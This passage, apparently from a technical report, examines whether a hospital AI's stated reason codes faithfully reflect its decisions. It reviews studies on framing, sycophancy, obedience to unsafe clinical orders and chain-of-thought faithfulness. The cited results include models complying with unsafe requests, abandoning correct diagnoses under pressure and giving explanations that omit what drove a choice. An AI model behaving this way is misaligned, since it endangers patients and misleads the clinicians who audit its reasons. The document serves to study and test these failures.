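Where possible, it is still worth having the hospital's software report, for every patient, how many in 100 survive and how many die, with the bed and without it. This is easy when the figures are in a database, but harder when a doctor's letter calls the patient "likely to deteriorate." The hospital also has to choose which number comes first. Zhang and colleagues always put success first, so their results don't show whether the advice would have been different, though just as consistent, with failure first. They also point out that a model's advice can be bad even when it is consistent.

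### Patients' questions

*This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether leading questions from patients change models' answers about treatments. It used 6,614 pairs of questions, such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?". Eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, received each question with summaries of the relevant clinical trials. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then judged whether each answer described the outcome as higher, lower, the same or uncertain with the treatment.

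Two answers reached the same conclusion 76.2% of the time when the researchers asked the same positive question twice, and 72.0% of the time when they asked one positive and one negative question. The change in wording added about four percentage points of disagreement to the 24 already there. This may slightly overstate the effect of wording, because the researchers never compared two answers to the same negative question. If negative questions produce more variable answers, some of the four points would be noise. The effect was about the same for technical and plain-language questions.

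Some of the pairs differ in meaning as well as wording, such as "My friend said X worked great" and "My friend said X didn't work." A model could reasonably mention the friend's experience, but that experience shouldn't change what the model says the trials found, so a changed conclusion is still a mistake.

The effect was larger in scripted four-turn conversations, where agreement fell from 78.4% to 70.7%. The scripts combined leading questions with friends' reports and growing insistence, and ended with the patient thanking the model for advice to take the treatment, or to avoid it, regardless of what the model had said. The larger effect therefore can't be attributed to wording alone.

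### An extra option

*Beyond Binary Audits* (Roy, Yu and Hernandez-Boussard, 2026) changed the answer options while keeping the patient descriptions the same. It used ten descriptions of patients in pain after surgery, each with eight combinations of race and gender. The models had to decide whether to prescribe an opioid and, if so, whether to supply one week or four. In a second version, they could also choose two weeks or "none of the above". A clinical expert had marked one week as correct for every patient. The table shows how often the models agreed with the expert.

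| Model | Two options | Four options | Two options, with guidelines | Four options, with guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 68% | 95% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 59% | 95% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20% | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15% | 0% | 88% | 63% |

Agreement fell by an average of 21 percentage points when the models worked from the case alone, and by 14 points when the prompt included passages from clinical guidelines. Roy and colleagues treat this as a loss of accuracy caused by the list of options, since the patients had not changed.

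The models may have been more consistent than that suggests. A doctor who thinks two weeks is ideal would choose one week over four, then switch to two when it became available, without changing her opinion. The original dataset offered the expert only one week or four, so nobody knows whether the expert would have preferred two weeks for some of these patients.

There is some evidence that the models favored the middle option for its position as well as its dose. In another set of cases, with added details such as a history of depression, the researchers changed the middle option from two weeks to three. If only position mattered, the models should have chosen it as often as before, but they chose it 7 percentage points less often on average. GPT-4o-mini's choices hardly changed. It chose the middle option in 90% of cases when it meant two weeks and 87% when it meant three. Roy and colleagues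 ran each prompt once and always listed the options in the same order, so they could not directly measure the variation between runs or the effect of position.

They also reversed the order of the guideline passages, which does count as framing in the strict sense because the advice was the same in either order. GPT-5.4's accuracy on whether to prescribe at all was 86% with the order reversed, compared with 99% when the order was random. The other three models stayed above 97%.

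If the hospital adds an intermediate bed as a third option alongside ADMIT and DECLINE, it can't assume that the old test results still hold, because the list of permitted decisions is part of the test.

### The patient's voice and fears

An unruptured brain aneurysm is a bulge in an artery that may or may not burst, and the choice between operating and waiting is often close. In *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations*, Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues (2026) took 67 such cases from an Australian hospital service and presented each in four ways: a clinician's summary, a neutral account by the patient, the patient's account with added anxiety about treatment, and the patient's account with added anxiety about going without it. They gave every version five times to Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro and took the majority answer.

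Depending on the model and the pair of versions, 78% to 97% of the recommendations stayed the same, counting only cases in which the model gave a definite answer both times. When the patient expressed anxiety about treatment, Claude went from recommending treatment to making no firm recommendation in ten cases, and never moved the other way. The shifts that the study lists imply that Claude gave a definite answer to both versions in 53 cases and the same answer in 51 of them, or 96%. Because this figure excludes the ten cases, it makes the patient's anxiety appear to have had almost no effect.

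Claude's hesitation may not be a mistake, since a patient's dread of surgery is a good reason to leave the decision open when the medical arguments are evenly balanced. The changes that occurred when the neutral patient's account replaced the clinician's summary are harder to defend. Gemini withdrew its recommendation to treat in seven cases, and ChatGPT switched from open surgery to a less invasive procedure in seven. Neither model made any changes in the opposite direction. The patient had expressed no preference that could justify these changes, though some may be noise, since the study does not report how often a second set of five runs would have produced a different majority.

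Across the two anxious versions, 18 of the models' shifts were away from what the patient's specialist team had decided, and 10 were towards it. These numbers are small, and the team had not been answering a frightened patient's question.

Evidence from other cases suggests that style has a modest effect on average. Yun and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gourabathina and colleagues in which changes to tone, sentence structure and demographic details shifted treatment recommendations by 7% to 9%.

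### Orders from a senior doctor

*Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2026) tested how 20 models respond to social pressure, using about ten million prompts. Each case contained an unsafe request, such as going ahead with a procedure without the patient's consent, and offered two unsafe responses and two safe ones. In the neutral condition, the model had the role of a staff member doing a routine task. Other conditions added pressure, such as a direct order from a senior doctor. Half the conditions also included a short safety prompt telling the model to check or escalate anything unsafe.

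These are the results without the safety prompt, from Omar's supplement to *LLMs Can Do Medical Harm*. The last column is the sum of the two unsafe responses.

| Cases | Condition | Most harmful response | Either unsafe response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | Neutral | 8.8% | 9.6% |
| | Senior doctor's order | 10.5% | 11.5% |
| Based on real discharge notes | Neutral | 42.3% | 48.6% |
| | Senior doctor's order | 43.5% | 48.0% |

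The order made a small difference in the invented cases. In the cases based on real notes, it made the most harmful response slightly more common but did not increase unsafe responses overall. The abstract of *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* describes "consistent obedience" to unsafe instructions under such cues, which is hard to reconcile with the second half of the table.

Even the neutral condition put some pressure on the models. The cases based on real notes included a request that the model skip a recommended step, often to save time or work, before any senior doctor appeared. The models complied with that request nearly half the time. The study can show how little an explicit order added, but not how the models would have behaved without an unsafe request. The safety prompt made a much bigger difference than the order did. When the senior doctor gave the order, the prompt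 cut the rate of the most harmful response in the real-note cases from 43.5% to 23.6%.

Studies that apply pressure in other ways have found much larger effects. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), simulated emergency patients tried over several turns to persuade 20 models to give them unnecessary care. Some models never gave in, while others always did. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also reports that models abandon correct diagnoses as pressure increases during a conversation. In *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, five models diagnosed only 35.5% of cases correctly when the prompt attributed a wrong diagnosis to a specialist. That last result involves more than pressure, because a specialist's opinion is normally evidence. A hospital should therefore be wary of assuming from the small differences in the table that its own model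 would resist pressure from a consultant.

### Why an unchanged decision is not enough

In most of the comparisons of equivalent wording and of the patient's voice, the models made the same decision under both versions, but they may still have described the case differently. Across all of Zhang and colleagues' pairs, the failure wording raised the models' own risk scores by an average of 0.29 on a five-point scale. The researchers also asked three people to rate 140 pairs of responses without knowing which wording the model had been given. The raters' average score for how risky the response made the action sound rose from 3.24 to 3.51 with the failure wording.

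These averages combine pairs with the same recommendation and pairs with different ones, so they can't be used to tell how often the description changed while the decision stayed the same. In the invented bed case, the model chose ADMIT for the woman under both wordings but gave different codes. A test that compares only decisions would record no change, so the hospital has to compare the codes as well.

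## When framing changes the stated reason but not the decision rule

If the woman with heart failure gets a bed under both wordings but with different reason codes, the hospital can't tell from her case alone whether the wording changed the decision rule or only the stated reason. To find out, it has to compare decisions and codes across many patients.

### What a change of wording can affect

A change of wording can affect the decision, the stated reason and the decision rule. The rule and the reason can change separately, which gives four possibilities:

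| Decision rule | Reason codes | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | The wording had no effect |
| Same | Different | The model treats patients as before but gives different reasons |
| Different | Same | The model treats some patients differently, and the codes give no sign of it |
| Different | Different | The codes may reflect a real change, or they may be wrong under both wordings |

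The table has no column for decisions because they follow from the rule, apart from random variation. A new rule changes the probability of admission for some patients, but the hospital won't notice unless it tests the model on those patients.

### Why equal decisions do not prove an equal rule

The invented rule fitted earlier gave severity a weight of 2.0, expected benefit 1.0 and the patient's wish for admission 0.2. Suppose the model uses this rule under the mortality wording but swaps the weights for severity and benefit under the survival wording. For patients who have stated no wish, the probabilities of admission are:

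| Patient | Mortality wording (severity 2.0, benefit 1.0) | Survival wording (severity 1.0, benefit 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Severe and likely to benefit | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Severe only | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Likely to benefit only | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Neither | 0.27 | 0.27 |

A hospital that tested only patients with both features would find the same admission rate under both wordings. It would also find the same overall admission rate if it tested equal numbers of all four kinds of patient, because the two columns have the same sum. Neither result would reveal that severely ill patients with little to gain from a bed were losing beds to patients who were less ill but would benefit more.

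In this version of the case, a switch from SEVERITY to EXPECTED_BENEFIT under the survival wording would be accurate, because expected benefit would then influence the decision more than severity. The hospital therefore has to check whether the wording changed the decision rule before it can conclude that the codes are inaccurate.

### Fitting the rule with both wordings at once

The hospital can do this with a single regression on the decisions from both wordings:

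log-odds of ADMIT = *a* + *b*<sub>S</sub>S + *b*<sub>B</sub>B + *b*<sub>W</sub>W + *f*F + *d*<sub>S</sub>FS + *d*<sub>B</sub>FB + *d*<sub>W</sub>FW

S is 1 if the patient is severely ill, B is 1 if the patient is likely to benefit, and W is 1 if the patient wants admission. Each is 0 otherwise. F is 1 for the mortality wording and 0 for the survival wording. The three *b*s are the weights under the survival wording. The *d*s, or frame-by-feature terms, are the amounts by which the mortality wording changes those weights. In the example with swapped weights, *d*<sub>S</sub> is +1.0 and *d*<sub>B</sub> is −1.0.

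The term *f* is a general change in the model's tendency to admit. If *f* were 0.5 and the *d*s were zero, the features would keep their weights, but a severely ill patient with little to gain would have an 82% chance of admission instead of 73%. The wording itself would then be a driver of the decision. The rule is the same under both wordings only if *f* and all the *d*s are zero.

Estimates from real data are rarely exactly zero, and a small test can easily miss a real change. Suppose the hospital writes 136 patient descriptions for each of the eight combinations of features and submits each description once in each wording. With 1,088 decisions per wording, the standard error of each frame-by-feature term is about 0.21, so an estimate of zero is compatible with a true change of up to about 0.4 in either direction.

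The hospital should decide beforehand how large a change it could tolerate. A limit of 0.3, for example, would allow the chance of admission to move from 50% to 57%. To rule out a larger change, the hospital would need at least 2,000 decisions in each wording, and more if the estimate was not close to zero.

### The same rule with different codes

Now suppose that the hospital has done enough testing to establish that the weights are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.2 under both wordings. It looks at the 136 patients who are severely ill, are likely to benefit and have stated no wish. The model admits 120 of them under each wording, with these invented codes:

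| Code | Survival wording | Mortality wording |
|---|---|---|
| EXPECTED_BENEFIT | 84 | 36 |
| SEVERITY | 18 | 66 |
| Any other code | 18 | 18 |
| Total | 120 | 120 |

Severity is the largest driver for all of these patients, so the share of codes that name the largest driver rises from 15% to 55%, even though the model decides the same way as before.

Chance can't explain the 40-point difference, since two batches of 120 admissions under the same wording would typically differ by about 6 percentage points in their share of a given code. A patient-by-patient comparison would make the effect look smaller. If the model drew each patient's code at random according to the shares in the table, two runs would give different codes for the same patient 47% of the time under the survival wording and 59% under the mortality wording, compared with 69% for one run under each.

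If two hospitals used the same model with different record templates, both would be using the same rule to admit such patients. But an auditor who read their annual totals would conclude that one hospital admits them mainly for their expected benefit and the other mainly for the severity of their illness.

The mortality wording doesn't necessarily make the codes more accurate, either. The model may write SEVERITY more often because the word suits a record about dying, and severity may happen to be the right answer for this group. The hospital can check this with the 136 patients who are likely to benefit but aren't severely ill, about 68 of whom the model admits. If 55% of these admissions also carry the code SEVERITY, the codes depend on the record's wording. If nearly all of them carry EXPECTED_BENEFIT, the mortality wording produces more accurate codes.

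### The argument that some codes must be unfaithful

A change in the codes can be evidence of unfaithfulness even if nobody knows which code is right. The argument runs as follows:

1. The code field asks for the principal reason for the decision.
2. The facts about the patients and the decision rule are the same under both wordings.
3. The principal reason for admitting a given patient is therefore the same under both wordings.
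4. The codes differ between the wordings by more than the noise floor.
5. Some of the codes therefore fail to give the principal reason, which makes them unfaithful in the strict sense.

In the invented table, 48 codes move from EXPECTED_BENEFIT to SEVERITY. If the admitted patients are alike under both wordings, at least 48 of the 240 codes must be wrong, whether the errors fall under one wording or both. According to the fitted rule, 156 codes are wrong, 102 under the survival wording and 54 under the mortality wording.

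The argument can't clear a model whose codes stay the same, since a model can attach the same wrong code to every admission.

### More than one true reason

The invented software requires only "one reason code", not the principal reason. If any true reason is acceptable, the argument fails at its first step, because severity and expected benefit both make admission more likely. In that case, 102 of the 120 codes (85%) are faithful under each wording. If only the principal reason counts, the faithfulness rate in the same table rises from 15% to 55%.

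The hospital can remove the ambiguity by asking the model for the feature whose absence would have lowered the chance of this decision the most. It could also ask the model to rank every code that applied and then compare the rankings. Neither helps much when two features have almost the same weight. If severity weighed 1.1 and benefit 1.0, a switch between them would matter little, and the hospital would do better to accept either code.

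### A reason chosen for the reader

People fit their explanations to the question they think they are answering. A doctor who asks why the woman got a monitored bed rather than an ordinary one wants to know how it would help her, while a doctor who asks why she got it ahead of a healthier patient wants to know how ill she is. One could argue that the two wordings suggest different questions and that each code correctly answers its own. The credit scorecard gives this argument some support, because its top reason also depended on the comparison.

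But the hospital's database stores the code without the question, so an auditor who counts codes can't tell that they correspond to different questions. The prompts don't contain different questions anyway, because the software inserts the same figures into one of two templates. The hospital can test the defence by stating the intended comparison in both versions of the prompt. If the codes then agree, the model was probably adapting its answer to an implied question. If they still change with the wording, this defence is much weaker.

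### When the wording itself is a driver

The argument also fails if the wording changes the decisions, as it did in about a third of the comparisons by Zhang and colleagues. Suppose *f* is 0.5, so that the mortality wording makes the model more likely to admit every patient. A patient who is neither severely ill nor likely to benefit then has a 38% chance of admission instead of 27%. If she is admitted, the wording contributed to the decision, but the hospital's list has no code for wording. For a severely ill patient, SEVERITY would still be correct, because its weight of 2.0 is much larger than the effect of the wording.

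If the decision rule stayed the same, a different internal calculation under each wording would not justify different reason codes, because the causal definition is based only on how decisions depend on the record.

### Changes that cancel out

Two wordings can also produce the same average rule while changing the rule for every patient. Suppose severity has a weight of 1.0 in heart failure and 3.0 in sepsis under the survival wording, and the mortality wording reverses these weights. With equal numbers of both illnesses, the pooled regression would find no frame-by-feature effect. But suppose expected benefit has a weight of 2.0 throughout. The largest driver for heart failure patients with both features would then change from benefit to severity, and a matching change in their reason codes would be accurate.

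Fitting the rule separately for each illness would show this. The hospital can also compare decisions on the same patients under the two wordings. If all 136 patients with both features have an 88% chance of admission, about 29 of them should get different decisions in two runs of the same wording. Many more disagreements between the two wordings would mean that the wording changed decisions for individual patients, even if the model admitted 120 of them under each wording.

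### A charged description that changed the weights

In *Same Facts, Different Updates*, Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026) compared neutral and morally charged wordings in a medical allocation task. Between March and May 2026, they tested GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5. Each model divided a probability between two patients competing for a treatment or for an earlier appointment. Person A's treatment always had an 85% chance of success, while Person B's had an 82.5% or 78.75% chance. After its first answer, the model received one more sentence contrasting the patients' social circumstances and answered again.

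For income, race and caregiving, the researchers wrote this sentence with neutral and charged wording, for example "lower-income background" and "disadvantaged background". In all four models, the charged wording about race shifted more probability to Person B than the neutral wording. GPT-5-mini switched its recommendation to Person B in 61% of runs with the neutral wording and 92% with the charged wording.

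This is a frame-by-feature effect, because the wording changed how much the patient's background counted. If the stated reasons also changed, they might have reflected a real difference in how the models decided. The wordings aren't fully equivalent, though. The charged version calls the patient's minority background "marginalized", which implies past disadvantage, and the charged caregiving sentence adds that the patient has significant family responsibilities. The system prompt told the models to focus on clinical considerations, so it is debatable whether any of this should have counted.

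The shifts also depended on whether the model could see its first answer. Neutral information about race raised GPT-5-mini's rate of recommending Person B by 45 percentage points with its first answer visible, but by only 5 points without it. The researchers tested the charged wording only with the first answer visible. In small additional tests with neutral wording, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 did not shift towards Person B, so the effect of charged wording may not carry over to those models.

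Every answer had to include a short explanation in a field named "reasoning", but Gibson and colleagues did not analyse these explanations. They collected the decisions and reasons under two wordings, and varied the patients' clinical and social features. Someone could use the same answers to check how often the explanations mentioned the patient's background, and whether the model still gave clinical reasons after switching to the patient with the lower chance of success.

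### Judgments that changed more than decisions

A model's opinions about a patient can change while its decision stays the same, even if it reports both accurately. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) gave 12 models, in 19 configurations, a choice between two people who needed a kidney. Patient B had a history of smoking, heavy drinking or drug use but had stopped, and both patients had the same prospects. The models could choose Patient A, Patient B or a random draw, and then rated Patient B's responsibility on scales from 1 to 7. The researchers varied whether the patients had known about the risk to their kidneys.

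| Measure | Patients knew the risk | Patients had no easy way to know |
|---|---|---|
| Patient B is responsible for the kidney failure | 5.07 | 2.08 |
| Patient B is at fault for not getting the kidney | 3.82 | 1.45 |
| Model chose Patient A | 24.2% | 7.5% |

The responsibility ratings fell sharply, while most decisions in both conditions still chose the random draw. This resembles a change in the stated reason without a change in the decision, but differs in two ways. First, what the patients knew is a fact about the case, so the models had good grounds for changing their ratings. Second, a responsibility rating is not a stated reason for the decision. A model that always chooses the random draw can correctly hold Patient B responsible in one case and not in another, because responsibility doesn't drive its choice.

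In a separate test, the researchers collected explanations from five configurations and found 279 cases in which the model rated Patient B highly responsible but still chose the random draw. In 97% of these, the explanation acknowledged the responsibility but set it aside for fairness. The researchers used a keyword search to get this figure, and they concede that the option of deciding at random almost implies a fairness reason.

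Hosseini and colleagues varied the wording of that option for five models. The models chose it 79.3% of the time as "decide randomly", 77.8% as "leave it to chance" and 73.5% as "flip a coin". The share fell to 59.1% for "decline to choose", but that is a different option because it doesn't allocate the kidney by chance. They collected explanations only for "decide randomly", so their data don't show whether the models' reasons would have changed with the wording.

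They also report that models apply the word "fault" less readily than "responsible", even when the scenario is identical. Their own averages raise doubts about this. Patient B had always stopped the harmful behaviour in the fault questions, but only half the time in the responsibility questions. On a common scale from 0 to 1, the models rated his responsibility for missing out on the kidney at 0.48 on average when he had stopped, and his fault at 0.47 when he had known the risk. The comparison is approximate because the responsibility questions didn't state what he had known, but it suggests that the choice of word had little effect.

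### Opposite choices with confident explanations

In the best-known test of equivalent wording, the stated reasons changed along with the decisions. Talboy and Fuller (2023), in *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, gave ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Bard a version of the disease problem, worded once in terms of people saved and once in terms of deaths. All three models chose one program under the first wording and the other under the second, and they gave long explanations for their choices. When the researchers retested Bard in August 2023, it chose consistently.

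If the wording alone caused a switch, an explanation that discussed only the merits of the chosen program was unfaithful because it omitted a cause of the decision. But this isn't a case of the stated reason changing while the decision rule stays the same. Talboy and Fuller report one choice for each model and wording in each round of testing, so random sampling could have produced some of the switches. Their prompt also told the models to answer without qualifiers or disclaimers, which may have made the explanations sound more certain. Much newer models have since replaced all three models.

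### Ethical language that followed the situation

The largest study of how framing affects stated reasons comes from business ethics. *When Algorithms Meet Ethics* (Westover, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, used 5,000 descriptions of difficult decisions in organisations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro each recommended for or against an action and justified the recommendation in a few sentences. The models answered in November 2024, and 14,306 of their responses contained a clear recommendation.

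Westover analysed the justifications with a topic model, which groups words that tend to appear together. The share of utilitarian language, which weighs costs and benefits, rose by 6.7 percentage points when the organisation was short of money. The language of duties and principles rose by 2.4 points when the possible harm was severe, and the language of virtue and justice rose by 4.4 points when procedures were fair. Westover calls this "adaptive rationalization" and suggests that models select an ethical framework to justify a conclusion that suits the context.

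The evidence doesn't establish that framing changes the stated reason but not the decision rule, because the study's "frames" were mostly changes of fact. In one case, a hospital has to decide whether to tell patients about a medication error. One version describes minor errors and a hospital in financial trouble, while the other describes possible serious complications and a budget surplus. Even an adviser whose principles stayed the same would talk more about duty when patients might be harmed and more about costs when the hospital was running out of money.

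Financial trouble also raised the share of recommendations in favour of the action by 12.0 percentage points, and severe harm lowered it by 11.3. The topic model had no term for the recommendation, so some of the change in language may come from the change in decisions. If the language of duty took up 21 points more of a typical refusal than of a typical approval, the extra refusals under severe harm would account for the whole 2.4-point rise in that language. Explaining the change under financial trouble this way would require a 56-point difference between approvals and refusals, which is less plausible. The vocabulary probably responded to the situation directly, but possibly only because the models mentioned the relevant facts.

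A check with 24 ethics experts doesn't separate reasons from decisions. The experts judged whether pairs of responses differed meaningfully in "recommendations or reasoning", so a pair could count as different because of the recommendation alone. They reported a difference in 67.2% of pairs from different conditions and 18.3% of pairs from the same condition.

The regression on the decisions illustrates the difference between *f* and the frame-by-feature terms, although a deadline is a fact rather than a choice of wording. An urgent deadline raised the log-odds of a recommendation in favour by 0.24. It also increased the weight of financial trouble by 0.14, compared with an overall weight of 0.51. So most of the deadline's effect was a general shift towards recommending in favour.

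The preprint has two other problems. In the printed hospital case, the question is whether to notify the patients, so a yes is the cautious answer. But elsewhere Westover treats a yes as approval of a questionable practice, and describes a yes in this case as a recommendation not to disclose. Westover also counts 417 cases in which exactly one of the three models gave an equivocal answer, but reports only 387 such answers in total.

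### A study that would measure all three

None of these studies measures the decision, the reason code and the decision rule together under two equivalent wordings. The framing studies by Zhang and colleagues and by Yun and colleagues don't either, because they compare answers without estimating how much each feature of a case affected them.

A hospital or research group could run such a study at modest cost. It would write 125 patient descriptions for each of the eight combinations of severity, expected benefit and stated wish, then submit each description twice in the survival wording and twice in the mortality wording, for 4,000 answers in total, or 2,000 per wording. Comparing the two runs of each version would give the noise floor, which is how often decisions and codes change when the wording stays the same.

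In each answer, the model would give a decision and one code. It would be instructed to name the feature whose absence would most have lowered the chance of that decision. The list needs a code for every feature that varies and an OTHER code for anything else. Before looking at the results, the researchers would decide how much change in the weights to tolerate. They would then fit the rule with frame-by-feature terms and repeat the fit for each illness.

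The researchers would then compare the codes separately for admissions and refusals, and for each combination of features, so that a change in who gets admitted isn't mistaken for a change in the reasons. If the weights stayed within the limit while the codes changed by much more than the noise floor, the wording would have changed the stated reason without materially changing the average rule. If the weights changed by more than the limit, the researchers would check whether the codes changed in the same direction.

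Two more versions of the prompt would help explain any change in the codes. One would give both the survival and the mortality figures, to show which code the model chooses when neither wording dominates. The other could replace the code names with the letters A to E and define each without words such as "survive" and "die". If the codes then no longer changed with the framing, the model had probably been matching the code names to words in the record.

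## Whether the stated reason plays any part in producing the decision

The tests so far change the patient's record and let the model write its own reason code. To find out whether the code influences the decision, the hospital has to change the code itself.

### Describing a decision and helping to cause it

A reason code can help cause the decision only if the model writes the code first. Even a code that influences the decision may not be faithful. Suppose the model writes SEVERITY because the head of cardiology referred the woman, and the word SEVERITY then makes ADMIT more likely. The code helped get her admitted, but someone reading it wouldn't learn about the referral.

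Researchers disagree about whether a stated reason must influence the decision to count as faithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a test that replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots and counts the chain as faithful only if the answer changes. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) call a chain "decorative" if it doesn't drive the answer, and "unfaithful" only if it also misdescribes what did. The second definition suits reason codes better, because the first would make every code written after its decision unfaithful, even if it accurately described what drove the decision.

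### Changing the code or the chain of thought

Testers have four main ways to interfere with a stated reason.

| What the tester does | If the decisions change | If they stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the code before the decision instead of after it | Writing something first matters, though perhaps not because of what the code means | Inconclusive, because a perfectly consistent model would give the same mix of decisions in both orders |
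| Supplies a different code and lets the model continue | The code influences the decision | The code has little or no influence for patients like these |
| Cuts the chain of thought short | The missing steps contributed | The model had already settled on its answer, or can work it out again from the record |
| Puts a mistake into the chain | The model relies on what it has written | The model ignores the chain, or corrects the mistake |

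The most direct test is to supply different codes and see whether the decision changes. In the earlier invented example, the model admits the woman 90% of the time after SEVERITY and 20% of the time after CAPACITY, so the code influences its decision.

The hospital can also work out how much of a clinical fact's effect passes through the code. Suppose the model writes SEVERITY for 80% of runs on the woman's record and CAPACITY for the rest. With normal oxygen and clear lungs in the record, it writes SEVERITY only 30% of the time, and admits her in 60% of runs after SEVERITY and 10% after CAPACITY. The hospital can supply either mix of codes with either record, which gives these invented admission rates:

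| Record | 80% SEVERITY, 20% CAPACITY | 30% SEVERITY, 70% CAPACITY |
|---|---|---|
| Low oxygen, fluid on the lungs | 76% | 41% |
| Normal oxygen, clear lungs | 50% | 25% |

When the model chooses its own code, changing the patient's symptoms takes it from 76% to 25%, a drop of 51 points. Changing only the code produces a drop of 35 points with the original record and 25 points with the edited record. So roughly half to two-thirds of the symptoms' effect on the decision passes through the code, and the rest comes directly from the record.

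The supplied codes should be ones the model sometimes writes for that patient anyway, because its response to a code that contradicts the record may reveal little about how it normally decides.

### What the order does

A survey experiment on affordable housing, *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), compared three formats: a choice alone, a choice followed by a brief explanation, and an explanation followed by a choice. The table shows how often the model's choice matched the one it made when it gave no explanation.

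| Model | Choice first | Explanation first | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 96.4% | 79.4% | 17.0 |
| Phi-4 14B | 79.4% | 70.3% | 9.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 64.7% | 33.9 |

An explanation written after the choice can't affect it, so the first column shows how much the altered instructions and random variation matter by themselves. They account for most of the disagreement for Phi-4 but almost none for Gemma. Writing an explanation first changed about a third of Gemma's choices.

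*Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) reports that training a model to write a rationale before its prediction made the predictions worse. Performance recovered when the researchers put the same rationales after the prediction. The suggested cause is that the training rationales were written with the diagnosis already known, whereas the trained model has to write its rationale without knowing the diagnosis and then base its prediction on what it wrote. A hospital could create the same problem by training a model on reason codes that its doctors chose after deciding, and then asking the model to give the code before its decision.

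A model that gives its reason first may also stop before it reaches an answer. In an image task described in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), this happened in 3.2% of one model's reason-first outputs, compared with none when the answer came first.

None of these experiments swapped the order of the code and decision fields in a medical JSON answer, which is the test the hospital needs. *The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) compared JSON with free text and found that emotional narratives had almost no effect on eight models' decisions in either format. That is mildly reassuring about using JSON, but it doesn't show which field to put first.

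Diffusion language models fill in a text over several passes instead of writing from left to right, so the order of the text doesn't show the order in which its parts were produced. According to *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026), these models can finalize the answer while the reasoning printed above it is still unsettled.

### Cutting short and corrupting the chain of thought

The standard tests of whether a model's stated reasoning affects its answer come from Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They used a model with 175 billion parameters (the numerical weights that training adjusts) and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, none devoted to medicine. In separate tests, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for the answer, inserted a mistake and let the model continue, replaced the reasoning with dots, and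 reworded it.

The chain changed the final answer more than 60% of the time in algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time in three sets of school science questions. The model got 28% of the algebra problems right without a chain and 43% with one. It got 96% of the easiest science questions right either way, so the chain had little to add. Dots in place of the chain did not improve accuracy, which suggests that the model wasn't using the extra length for hidden calculation. In a further experiment, larger models relied less on the chain for most tasks.

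Lanham and colleagues caution that neither result is conclusive, because reasoning produced after the model has reached an answer may still be accurate, and reasoning that affects the answer may be unfaithful in some other way.

Results on medical exam questions look more like those on the science questions than those on the algebra. Xu and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, on four sets of medical exam questions. For 11 of the 14, deleting, reordering or altering steps in the chain of reasoning left accuracy within 1.6 percentage points of its original level. Among nine open models, asking for a chain of reasoning changed accuracy by a median of −0.4 percentage points.

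Accuracy can stay the same even when answers change, if corrupting the chain makes some right answers wrong and as many wrong answers right. That probably didn't happen in Qwen2.5-14B, which changed at most 1% of its answers under four of the seven kinds of edit, including one that replaced a decisive word. But the question was still available, so a model could ignore the damaged chain and solve the problem again. The result shows that these models can answer exam questions without the written chain, though an intact chain may still influence their answers.

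The researchers also edited the questions, in one example changing "acute" mountain sickness to "chronic". Llama 3.1 8B still wrote about acute mountain sickness and recommended the same drug. Across the open models, 72.9% of such edits led the model neither to mention the new fact nor to change its answer. Keeping the answer was usually reasonable, since two clinicians who checked 197 edited questions found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. The failure to mention the new fact is more troubling, although a sound explanation needn't repeat every fact. Most of the models were small, and several are old.

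A model's decision can also differ from its reasoning without any interference. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) found that in 3.1% to 9.1% of cancer questions, depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned the correct next step but the decision didn't follow it. The scoring software checked for a mention, so these figures may include cases where the reasoning raised the correct step and then rejected it.

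### A model that does use its written observations

The closest experiment to swapping a reason code comes from medical imaging. Zhou, Sheng and Shen (2026), in *Med-Agentic*, trained a model to write a series of observations before its diagnosis, each with one of 14 tags, such as colour or margin. For 6,033 images, they then edited one tag or observation, kept everything else the same and had the model rewrite only the diagnosis.

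| Edit | Diagnoses that changed |
|---|---|
| Change only the tag | 3.2% |
| Delete an irrelevant observation | 4.6% |
| Delete a relevant observation | 13.4% |
| Replace an observation with one that contradicts it | 22.8% |

Random variation can't explain these figures, because restoring the original text always restored the original diagnosis. When a contradictory observation changed the diagnosis, 72.4% of the new diagnoses moved towards the alternative the researchers had specified beforehand. The content of the observations therefore helped to produce the diagnosis, at least in a model trained to work this way. Even so, more than three-quarters of the contradictory observations left the diagnosis unchanged while the image was still available to the model.

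The small effect of the tags suggests that a bare label may influence a model much less than a sentence does. But a reason code could have more influence than a tag, because a code such as CAPACITY hints at a refusal, while a tag such as "colour" doesn't favour any diagnosis.

Zhou and colleagues trained their model on reasoning chains written by another model. For the original chains, they gave that model the correct diagnosis and told it to hide this and make the reasoning read like a blind examination. When they withheld the diagnosis from the chain-writing model and trained again, accuracy fell only from 69.7% to 67.2%, so most of the benefit didn't depend on the chain-writing model knowing the diagnosis.

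### Reading and changing the model's activations

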